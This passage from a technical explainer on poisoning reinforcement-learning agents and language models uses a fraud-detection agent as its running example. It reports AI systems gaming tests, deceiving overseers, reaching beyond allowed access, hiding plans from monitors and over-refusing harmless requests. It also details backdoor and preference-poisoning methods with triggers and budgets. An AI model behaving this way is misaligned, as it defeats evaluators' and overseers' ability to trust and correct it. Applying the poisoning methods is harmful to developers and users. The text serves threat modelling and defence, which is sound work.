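Poisoning the dynamics does not always work, as the two-state example shows. If the attacker makes "stay" lead to B, the agent still gets a reward of 1 for staying before it moves, so staying is worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, more than the 4.5 for going. No other rearrangement of the transitions between A and B helps, because an agent that always goes earns at most 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. Staying once would add a reward of 1 and at worst delay the other rewards by a step, which reduces the total by at most 0.5.

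In a four-state simulation by Rakhsha and colleagues, poisoning the rewards always worked, but poisoning the dynamics became impossible when the attacker wanted a margin above 0.85. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) extends the analysis to an attacker who controls both, which makes the attack easier. In the two-state example, once "stay" leads to B, the attacker needs to add just over 1 to the reward for "go" instead of just over 5.5. The builder of the payment company's simulation might control both the rewards and the dynamics.

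### Backdoors in agents

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that played Atari games. During training, they occasionally added a small patch to the corner of the screen, then set the reward to +1 if the agent took the attacker's chosen action and −1 otherwise. They poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%.

The agents played normally without the patch and chose the attacker's action at least 99% of the time when it was present. In the game *Breakout*, agents with this backdoor lost a life after about 25 steps with the patch on screen, compared with 723 for a clean agent. The attack worked even when the attacker could change the observations and rewards but not the agent's actions, as the supplier of a training environment could.

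A fixed reward of +1 or −1 can be too weak when other actions have better long-term results. Suppose the trigger appears in state A and the attacker wants the agent to choose "go". Going is worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. Staying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, because the trigger has usually gone by the next step and the agent can keep earning 1 per step. Since staying is worth more, the agent learns to ignore the trigger.

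*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) solved this problem by adjusting the poisoned rewards to cancel the value of whatever follows. In the example, the attacker records a reward of 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 for "go" and 0 − 9 = −9 for "stay". Adding the future value back gives 1 for going and 0 for staying, so the agent goes. The attacker also corrects the reward for the previous step so that the agent's behaviour without the trigger does not change.

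The trigger used by Rathbun and colleagues worked every time in six simulated tasks, including driving, bitcoin trading and two Atari games. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents earned at least 96.5% as much reward as agents trained without poisoning. In a highway driving task, poisoning 0.25% of observations gave an attack success rate above 95%. A version of TrojDRL that did not alter actions reached only 57.2% on the same task with a 0.5% poisoning budget. Rathbun and colleagues cut the poisoning rate to 0.0006% in the trading task by poisoning only when the trigger was not yet fully reliable.

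Attacks with such small poisoning budgets require extensive access. SleeperNets assumes the attacker has broken into the computer that trains the agent and can edit the training records after each complete run through the task. A company hired to run the training could do this, but a thief with a few stolen cards could not.

The trigger could still be something a thief can produce. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) has the environment generate the trigger, so nobody needs to alter observations before they reach the agent. For the fraud agent, a rigged simulation could include payments of one exact amount and reward the agent for approving them.

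More complicated backdoors have been less reliable. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors, describes mixed results with agents designed to turn against their users later and with several agents learning together.

### Language models with automatic graders

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks that a program can grade. The model writes several answers to a maths or programming problem. The grader compares each answer with a reference answer, or runs the code in an isolated environment to see whether it passes a set of tests. Outsiders can supply every part of this process:

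- **Tasks** may come from public collections or websites. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, used science questions adapted from the web and programming problems from coding sites and competitions.
- **Reference answers and tests** often come with the tasks. If a test is wrong, a grader that works perfectly will reward wrong code.
- **Graders and tools** may be shared software. Whoever maintains it can change the rewards or what the model sees when it runs a command.

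A common training method makes false tests especially powerful. It scores each answer relative to the model's other answers to the same task:

advantage = (reward − mean reward)/standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If four pass, each has an advantage of 1. If a false test passes only one unusual answer, that answer has an advantage of about 2.6, so training pushes the model towards it much harder.

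Guo and colleagues poisoned only the tasks, not the grader. They added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000, about 1.5% to 2.5% of the total. When the trigger was present, the trained models gave harmful answers to 60% to 76% of test requests, compared with 9% to 25% for the original models. Without the trigger, they were about as safe as models trained on clean tasks, and they were equally good at maths, science and programming.

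The number of poisoned tasks mattered more than their share of the training data, as in the pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to plant a similar backdoor. But when Guo and colleagues tested other kinds of harmful behaviour, using 200 examples for each method, the reinforcement learning backdoor succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the fine-tuning backdoor.

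A practical weakness of the attack is that its trigger is a long set of instructions, which a developer could search for more easily than a single rare word. The experiments do not show how much damage false tests or altered tools would do. A developer should still check who wrote the tests and tools, because these can change the reward more directly than a task's wording can.

(Graders can also reward the wrong behaviour with no attacker involved, and people can give false ratings. The next two sections cover these problems.)

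### Defences and their assumptions

If nobody can change any reward by more than the lower threshold from Zhang and colleagues, the agent is guaranteed to eventually learn the correct policy. They suggest raising this threshold by designing rewards so that the best action is much better than the alternatives.

This guarantee assumes many small changes, but a cardholder makes a few large ones. A false dispute lowers the fraud agent's reward for approving an honest payment by 51, from +1 to −50. If the reward for declining is 0 and each payment is a separate decision, the threshold is only 0.5.

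A limit on the number of false rewards describes this attacker better. Suppose cardholders falsely dispute a share q of the honest payments at one shop. The average reward for approving a payment there is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−50) = 1 − 51q

This is negative if q is more than 1/51, or about 2%. At a shop with 1,000 payments, 20 false disputes could teach the agent to decline every payment. If 1% of payments already lead to genuine disputes, ten false ones are enough. Hiding fraud is much more expensive, because a thief would need more than 50 undisputed payments for every disputed one to make that kind of payment worth approving.

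Medians helped the network-traffic detector of Rubinstein and colleagues resist chaff, but they offer little help here because genuine fraud also produces rare, extreme rewards. An agent trained on medians would ignore the genuine fraud along with the false disputes.

An engineer could look for signs that an attacker has made the smallest possible change. In another two-state experiment by Ma and colleagues, the poisoned values ended up exactly on the edge of the attacker's target region. If two very different actions suddenly have almost equal values, someone may have altered the rewards just enough to change the choice. This check fails if the attacker makes a larger change.

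The partition-and-vote method of Levine and Feizi could also work with logged data if the company grouped the records by card or merchant and trained one agent on each group. The guarantee would cover a single decision about a given payment, but not automatically a sequence of decisions, because one changed decision can alter the payments that follow.

Methods for finding backdoors in classifiers have had limited success with agents. Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering, which looks for inputs that lead a network to the same answer for different reasons. It failed because there were too few poisoned states to form their own group, and because the agent had more than one legitimate reason for the same action. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, produced a recognisable patch when the backdoor made the agent take one particular action,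 but failed when it made the agent act at random. The language model backdoors were also hard to remove, with four defences lowering the attack success rate by only about 10% on average.

Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating the computers used for training and developing better ways to detect attacks. Their own method can produce unusually large reward changes, which a scan for outliers might find. Neither isolation nor such a scan would stop false disputes, which reach the agent through the normal channel and have the same value as real ones.

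The control group described earlier is more useful against false disputes. Without it, the agent could keep declining every payment at the shop long after the attacker stops. The company should investigate any disputes in the control group, since the attacker may file false ones there too.

### The threat-model entry for the fraud agent

The fraud agent needs two entries in the threat model because the people who can file disputes have very different access from the company that builds the simulation. The company's budget includes both the share and the number of states poisoned in the Atari experiments, since those experiments do not show which matters more.

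| Field | False disputes | Dishonest simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | +1 for an approved payment with no dispute, −50 for a disputed one | Simulated payments and their rewards |
| Who can change it | A rival merchant who pays cardholders to dispute honest purchases, and who does not know the reward values | The supplier of the simulation, who controls observations, rewards and dynamics |
| Attack budget | 10 to 20 disputes per 1,000 payments at the target shop: 1% to 2% of its payments, but at most 0.002% of the company's 1,000,000 | 250 to 20,000 of 1,000,000 simulated payments: 0.025% to 2% |
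| Attacker's goal | Availability: the agent declines honest payments at that shop | Integrity: the agent approves stolen-card payments of one exact amount |
| Visible symptom | Disputes at the shop rise, then approvals fall, then disputes fall too; the company's overall approval rate hardly changes | Missed frauds share an amount; a scan may find unusually large rewards; normal test results do not change |
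| Test | In a trusted simulation, falsely dispute 5, 10, 20 and 40 of every 1,000 honest payments at one shop. Retrain, and measure how many honest payments the agent declines. Then stop the disputes, and compare how fast it recovers with and without a control group | Ask a separate team to plant a trigger amount in copies of the simulation, using 250, 2,000 and 20,000 payments. Train an agent on each, and measure how much known fraud passes with and without the trigger. Check whether the reward scan finds the planted payments |

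## Reward definitions that reward the wrong behaviour

The attackers in the previous section had to change a reward, an observation or a simulation. An agent can also learn harmful behaviour without any tampering if its engineers defined the reward badly.

A reward definition can reward the wrong behaviour in three ways. In reward hacking, the agent scores well through behaviour that the rules allow but the engineers did not want. In reward tampering, the agent changes the mechanism that calculates its score. Third, an outsider who knows what earns reward can supply it to make the agent act in the outsider's interest.

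### Hacking a reward or tampering with it

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) mentions two early examples of programs exploiting how they were scored. One program returned an empty list as its answer to a sorting task, since an empty list counts as sorted. Another deleted the file containing the target output. Only the second program interfered with the scoring itself, which depended on that file.

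*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes how an agent could tamper with its reward. A program calculates the reward from data about the world, and people may be able to update that program. The agent could change the program, the feedback used to train it, or the data it receives. The agent has a reason to do so if it can and the change would raise the reward it observes. The payment company's fraud agent can only approve a payment, decline it or ask for a code, so it cannot edit its reward program. An agent that could run commands on the company's servers might be able to.

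Other sources classify these failures differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead separates flawed rewards from training environments with too few constraints, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. This division helps engineers choose between rewriting the reward and adding constraints to the environment.

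### Blocking every payment

Suppose the fraud agent handles 1,000 payments. Ten are frauds that would each cost the company $500, and the other 990 are honest sales that each earn it $2. The engineers want the agent to prevent fraud, so they write a reward that only subtracts the money lost to fraud.

| Policy | Frauds stopped | Honest sales blocked | Company's profit | Reward as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
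| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | −$3,020 | −5,000 |
| Careful | 8 | 50 | $880 | −1,000 |
| Strict | 9 | 400 | $680 | −500 |
| Block everything | 10 | 990 | $0 | 0 |

The careful policy earns $1,880 from 940 honest sales and loses $1,000 to the two frauds it misses. A policy that blocks everything earns nothing but gets the highest reward.

An agent that starts by approving everything and moves down the table would look like a success at first, because its reward and the company's profit rise together. After the careful policy, its reward keeps rising while profit falls. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which real performance similarly improved and then suddenly collapsed while the reward kept rising.

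Language models can make a similar mistake. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "decision hacking", in which a model trained with lopsided rewards refuses harmless or ambiguous requests too often. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning made some such failures more common, rather than merely leaving old ones in place. In many settings, a separate, more trusted judge was more likely than average to reject answers whose scores had risen during training.

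Rewarding the fraud agent for each fraud it stops, instead of penalizing it for losses, would create a different problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and so makes more of them. Similarly, a fraud agent could let a thief's first small payment through to encourage larger attempts, then earn a reward for blocking each one.

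### When a simplified reward is safe

Skalse and colleagues ask whether a simplified reward can ever be safe to optimise. Let J₁(π) be the value of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its value under the reward as written. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies Π and an environment, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The written reward ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, since it places blocking everything above the careful policy.

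Their main theorem is that if Π contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on Π are equivalent on Π. A reward is trivial on Π if it gives every policy in Π the same value, and two rewards are equivalent on Π if they rank those policies identically. Π contains an open set if it includes a policy from which the agent can slightly raise or lower the probability of any action in any state without leaving Π. The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent has at least two actions and can reach every state, and that rewards depend only on the current step. It holds whatever the actions lead to.

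The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. In the fraud example, if the agent stops x frauds and blocks y honest sales,

profit = −3,020 + 500x − 2y

reward as written = −5,000 + 500x

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 500 for each fraud it stops, which saves $500, while each honest sale it blocks loses $2 of profit. If the agent can vary both numbers freely, it could stop one more fraud by blocking 300 more honest sales, which would raise the reward by 500 and lower profit by $100. Subtracting a penalty for each blocked sale reduces the problem, but only a penalty in exactly the right proportion to the fraud reward removes it. With a penalty of 1.99 instead of 2, blocking 251 sales to stop one fraud raises the reward by 0.51 and lowers profit by $2.

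This example also shows how strict the definition is. Nobody would worry about losing $2, yet under the theorem it counts the same as losing the whole business. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that hacking won't necessarily happen just because a reward is hackable. They suggest counting only reversals where the loss exceeds some minimum amount.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the written reward, because that set contains an open set. It doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, such as the four in the table. Any charge between about $1.43 and $5.05 per blocked sale ranks those four correctly. A charge of exactly 10/7 dollars, about $1.43, ties the careful and strict policies but reverses no pair, so the resulting reward is unhackable but not equivalent to profit.

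Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, some non-trivial reward is unhackable without being equivalent to the true one. That reward need not be a simpler version of the true reward, as it is in this example, because a non-trivial reward that only adds ties to the true ranking does not always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the first result by adding a condition: the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. The paper also shows that even a correct reward can rank two policies the wrong way round when the agent trains in an inaccurate simulation, and that the guarantee for finite lists does not carry over to this case. If the company's simulated customers always try again after a wrongful block, blocking will look less harmful than it is.

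### Supplying the reward from outside

A badly written reward also helps attackers. Suppose a rival wants the agent to block an honest shop that makes 1,000 sales of $50 each. A false complaint costs the company a $50 refund and its $2 margin. If the agent's reward is the company's profit, k false complaints make the shop worth

2 × (1,000 − k) − 50k = 2,000 − 52k

This is negative once k reaches 39. If the reward counts only losses, honest sales earn the agent nothing, so in principle a single complaint makes blocking the shop the better choice. Real training is noisy, and one complaint might have no effect, but leaving out the value of honest sales greatly reduces the number of complaints the rival needs. The rival could discover this without seeing the reward code, by noticing that shops disappear after one or two complaints.

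False complaints are a form of reward poisoning, but an outsider can also supply rewards without lying. A thief who owns a shop could make real purchases there with their own cards, which nobody will dispute. If the agent judges the shop by its average reward, these purchases can offset a stolen-card payment. When the reward equals profit, offsetting one $500 fraud takes 250 purchases that each earn the company $2. The thief's shop pays that $2 in fees on each purchase, so hiding the fraud costs the thief the $500 it brings in. The earlier reward of +1 and −50 lacks this protection, because the 50 or so purchases needed to hide a fraud could be for tiny amounts.

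### From a boat race to frontier models

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, in which researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. The researchers had assumed that the score reflected the aim of finishing the race.

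Recent language models can look for loopholes in a test more deliberately. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports results published in June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measured how often a model reward hacked under different instructions. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", 95% when it asked for methods the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when it asked the model not to reward hack. The review does not give the number of runs, so the differences between prompts may be due to chance, but no instruction came close to stopping the behaviour.

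A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost unusable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

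| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It notes that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate of cheating. In its own system card (a report published with a model), OpenAI admits to "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", according to R&D World.

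The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking skill by having them find a hidden code without breaking the rules. It used an automated monitor to check each model's reasoning and actions for cheating. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong in fewer than half of cases. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

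Other tests give much lower rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), by Kunvar Thaman, measured how often models with access to tools took shortcuts. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning, which had a rate of 0.6%. The difference suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the shortcuts, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

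*EvalSafetyGap* argues against combining such figures into a single rate, because reading hidden tests and exploiting a learned reward are different behaviours. A sound report should state whether the model could see the tests, how many independent runs there were, who decided what counted as an exploit and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed.

It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with one model family as an exception, and a third that found the opposite.

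Agents also cheat outside tests. Rogero describes a study by the research group Transluce of real coding sessions, in which agents overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises a study of internal models at four AI companies, says that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to have done so. METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

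### What else a model learns from cheating

A general-purpose model that learns to exploit its reward can start to misbehave in other ways too, whereas a fraud agent that learns to block everything is only bad at detecting fraud. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned to reward hack in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses to train its products. Rogero reports that these models became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

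A more successful remedy was "inoculation prompting", in which researchers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns the exploits, but because it is following instructions, it seems less likely to become dishonest in general. Researchers do not fully understand why this works. The Anthropic researchers recommend it as one defence among several.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions of this kind can leave a model that shows the wider misbehaviour only when something in the context triggers it. Such a model could pass ordinary tests, much like a model with a backdoor, even though nobody planted one.

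### Remedies and where the problem moved

**Adding measures.** The payment company could charge the agent $2 for each honest sale it blocks. The agent would then gain by blocking up to 249 honest sales to stop one fraud. But this charge leaves out the future sales lost when some customers never return after a wrongful block. If such a customer would have made 20 more purchases, the true cost of the block is $42, and blocking more than 11 such sales to stop one fraud loses money.

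Engineers can use people's judgements to find such omissions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is not hackable for a set of two policies: the best policy under the repaired reward and a trusted reference policy. This guarantee is useful when deciding whether to replace an old system, but it does not cover other policies the agent might try during training.

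**Hidden tests.** A measure that does not affect the reward can reveal hacking that the reward does not show. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log real measures of success separately from the training reward, and says the typical symptom of hacking is a reward that rises without real improvement. The payment company could track profit, using the control group described earlier to estimate what the blocked payments were worth. Its agent cannot read those records, but GPT-5.6 Sol could reach its hidden tests. Hiding a test from a model that can run code therefore also requires securing the computer that stores it.

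Telling a model not to cheat has mixed results. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following rates on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

| Task | Model | No instruction against hacking | Instruction against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
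| Using a computer's interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less and responded better to the instruction, but the older one hacked more on interface tasks when told not to.

Developers can also have a second model read the first one's written reasoning and flag plans to cheat. But penalising the first model for flagged plans during training is risky. Rogero cites a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers in which such penalties could teach a model to keep cheating while hiding its intentions from the monitor.

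**Better task design.** In the boat race, the points for hitting targets were a shaping reward, a small reward given along the way to make a long task easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) explains that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward adds points when the agent makes progress and subtracts them if it goes back, so a boat that circled back to its starting point would gain nothing overall.

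Closing loopholes generally reduces reward hacking, according to Rogero, but capable agents often look for others. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, their agents tried other commands. In July 2026 OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Everitt and colleagues judged when they wrote their paper that agents were mostly incapable of serious tampering, but that is no longer safe to assume.

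Everitt and colleagues also look for agent designs that remove the reason to tamper. In one design, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would change that function, so it gains nothing by rewriting the function to give a high score. But such an agent might also resist correction by its engineers, since the corrected function could lead it to do things that score badly under the current one.

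**Limits on optimisation.** Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies or controlling how hard the agent optimises. The payment company could let its agent choose only among a few sets of blocking rules that people have checked. It could also stop training when profit begins to fall, even if the reward is still rising. In the example, stopping then would leave the company with the careful policy. Either limit may exclude a better policy, because nobody put it on the list or because it would have appeared later in training. Both limits also depend on measuring profit accurately, which is why the control group matters.

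### Whether it belongs in a threat model

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues reasonably leaves out failures that happen without an attacker. A badly written reward has no attacker whose aims and access a team could describe, and the fix is usually a better specification rather than tighter access. A team that adds every possible design mistake to its threat model may also spend less time on real attackers.

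Some publications consider attacks and unintentional failures together. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from a US commission on AI and national security, discusses malicious attacks and lists reward hacking among the unintentional failures of AI systems. It draws on *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Kumar and colleagues, which Microsoft publishes as part of its security guidance. Neither document treats reward hacking as an attack, so they support including it in a security review more than calling it a threat.

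The rival merchant is a stronger reason to include it. The mistake in the reward cut the number of complaints the rival needed from 39 to possibly one, so the company cannot estimate how many complaints an attack would take without examining the reward. Some agents also now behave enough like intruders that the same defences apply. The attempt to get into AISI's systems set off a security alert, and AISI credits secure design with preventing a breach.

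The payment company should record reward hacking in its threat model as a failure with no attacker. It should keep the rate of reward hacking separate from attack success rates, because nobody chose the failure as a goal. For the false disputes entry, it should also repeat the simulated disputes with each proposed version of the reward, to see which version takes the most disputes to mislead.

| Field | Entry |
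|---|---|
| Signal | A reward that subtracts fraud losses and ignores the value of honest sales |
| Who can change it | The engineers who write the reward; no outsider is needed |
| Attack budget | None |
| Attacker's goal | No attacker; the agent maximises the reward as written, at the expense of honest customers |
| Visible symptom | The reward keeps rising while approvals and profit fall |
| Test | In a trusted simulation, train agents with charges of $0, $1, $2 and $5 for each blocked honest sale. Save each agent at regular intervals, and plot its reward beside the company's profit. The reward fails the test if profit falls while the reward rises |

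## Rewards learned from human ratings

Engineers can write a formula for money lost to fraud, but it is much harder to write one for a clear and fair answer to a complaint. Developers of language models therefore often show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose the payment company has a language model that assesses each disputed payment and recommends siding with the cardholder or the merchant. Training it with RLHF takes four steps:

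1. The model writes two assessments of the same dispute.
2. A reviewer picks the better one.
3. Engineers train a reward model on thousands of these choices, so that it can score any assessment.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model (the policy) to write assessments that score highly.

The second and third steps are supervised learning, so false labels can corrupt them. The fourth step reinforces answers that score well, including those the reward model overrates. A reviewer's false choices can therefore create an error in the reward model that the policy learns to exploit.

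### From choices to scores

RLHF normally links choices to scores with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If people prefer A 90% of the time, the fitted gap r_A − r_B is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

If an attacker flips 30% of these labels at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the comparisons, and the gap falls to ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66. Flipping half the labels at random reduces the gap to zero, and flipping more than half reverses it. An attacker who flips only the choices in favour of A can reverse the gap by flipping just over 40% of all the labels.

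In the fourth step, developers usually maximise

average reward − λ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If A and B start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.66 makes the policy choose A 99.9% of the time, so flipping 30% of the labels would do almost no harm. But if the attacker flips 60%, B wins 58% of the recorded comparisons and the policy chooses B 96% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but it can similarly make the policy strongly favor an answer that the data only slightly favors.

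It is hard for an attacker to flip most of the labels when honest reviewers rate the same kind of answer. The attacker can avoid competing with them by using a trigger, such as a phrase that occurs only in the attacker's comparisons. If there are 200 of these comparisons, they could be 0.5% of the data but 100% of the evidence about what people prefer when the phrase is present. The attacker still needs enough examples for the reward model to learn to respond to the phrase.

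*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. When the attacker selected the most influential examples to poison, a backdoor needed as little as 0.5% of the data, while attacks without a trigger needed about 25%.

### Corrupting the reward model and the policy

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a dishonest rater who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to them, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The rater wants the model to obey any harmful request containing the word. They simulated the attack on about 42,500 comparisons from a public data set.

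Poisoning 212 comparisons (0.5%) was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer of two answers from 73.3% to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Getting the backdoor into the final model took about ten times as many poisoned comparisons.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Reward model's accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor in the final model? |
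|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

The reward model is almost as inaccurate at 4% poisoning as at 5%, so its accuracy does not explain why only the 5% attack worked. During policy training the attacker can no longer write or label answers, so the policy has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reward it. More poisoned prompts give the policy more chances to do so. The attack also worked at 3% when policy training lasted twice as long or when the attacker targeted a single topic.

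Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. Their result also depends on the developer reusing the raters' prompts in policy training and not checking the labels.

A 2026 follow-up by Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, suggests that poisoning 5% of the comparisons may not be enough by itself. Rando and Tramèr had also put the poisoned examples into the supervised fine-tuning that comes before RLHF, although they report that the attack works without this. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues tested the two stages separately and found that poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect when the fine-tuning data was clean. A backdoor planted in fine-tuning almost disappeared after clean preference training. When they poisoned both stages with the same trigger, the attack succeeded on the larger models they tested, which had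 up to 8 billion parameters. The paper is unclear about the result for poisoned comparisons alone, because it attributes that result to a 1.7-billion-parameter model that it elsewhere calls entirely resistant.

DPO was easier to attack. Poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons gave a 92.8% success rate, and poisoning 1% of them plus 0.5% of the fine-tuning examples that teach refusal gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues treat these as equal amounts of poisoning, but there were only 4,500 refusal examples, so about 23 poisoned ones replaced a much larger number of poisoned comparisons.

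These combined attacks used the same trigger in both stages. When two attackers used different triggers, neither had much effect on a model trained with a separate reward model. The main danger is therefore one attacker with access to both stages, or two who cooperate. The payment company should check whether the same contractor writes its fine-tuning examples and rates its assessments.

### How much models differ

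*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 22 models, mainly using DPO. In one test, 3% of the training comparisons contained a trigger sentence and a preferred answer that mentioned a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla. After training, the trigger raised the rate of such mentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and 81.9 points in the most vulnerable.

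Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. A small increase is also weak evidence of safety, because it may depend on the trigger. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla 5.6 points more often after the trigger "What do you think?", but 93.6 points more often after "energy saving mode".

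Fu and colleagues conclude that even a very small amount of poison can have a large effect, but their own formulas suggest otherwise. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, they fitted

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned share of the data. This gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% with 1% and 4.5% with 3%. The effect grows quickly at higher shares but is tiny at first.

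A model can also learn a preference that has little effect on what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make models criticise AI when a trigger was present. The attack success rate was 30% for one model and 7% for another, although the models had partly learned to assign higher probability to the poisoned answers. Engineers should therefore test the text the final model writes as well as the probabilities it assigns to answers.

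### Votes from ordinary users

In the voting attack by Hillel and colleagues described earlier, the random choice between a true and a false statement makes the false one appear often enough to upvote, but not so often that training has nothing left to reinforce. Because everyone uses the same model, one person's votes can change the answers other people receive.

Adding the target question to the attacker's prompt raised the share of false choices in the multiple-choice test from 51% to 65%. In a test with fake financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of false choices from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, but they compared longer training with a higher poisoned share and did not vary the amount of clean data.

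Open-ended answers were harder to change. The model stated the false facts in only 16% of them, even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples came from the attacker. Insecure code was easier to plant. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, 60% of the model's programs switched off a security check. Under DPO, the false facts appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. These effects are much weaker than the main results, which used another training method, although the researchers call them comparable.

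### Honest votes and flattery

In the GPT-4o update described earlier, honest user votes probably made the model more flattering because, as OpenAI says, user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Checking for false labels would not have helped, because the users did like those answers.

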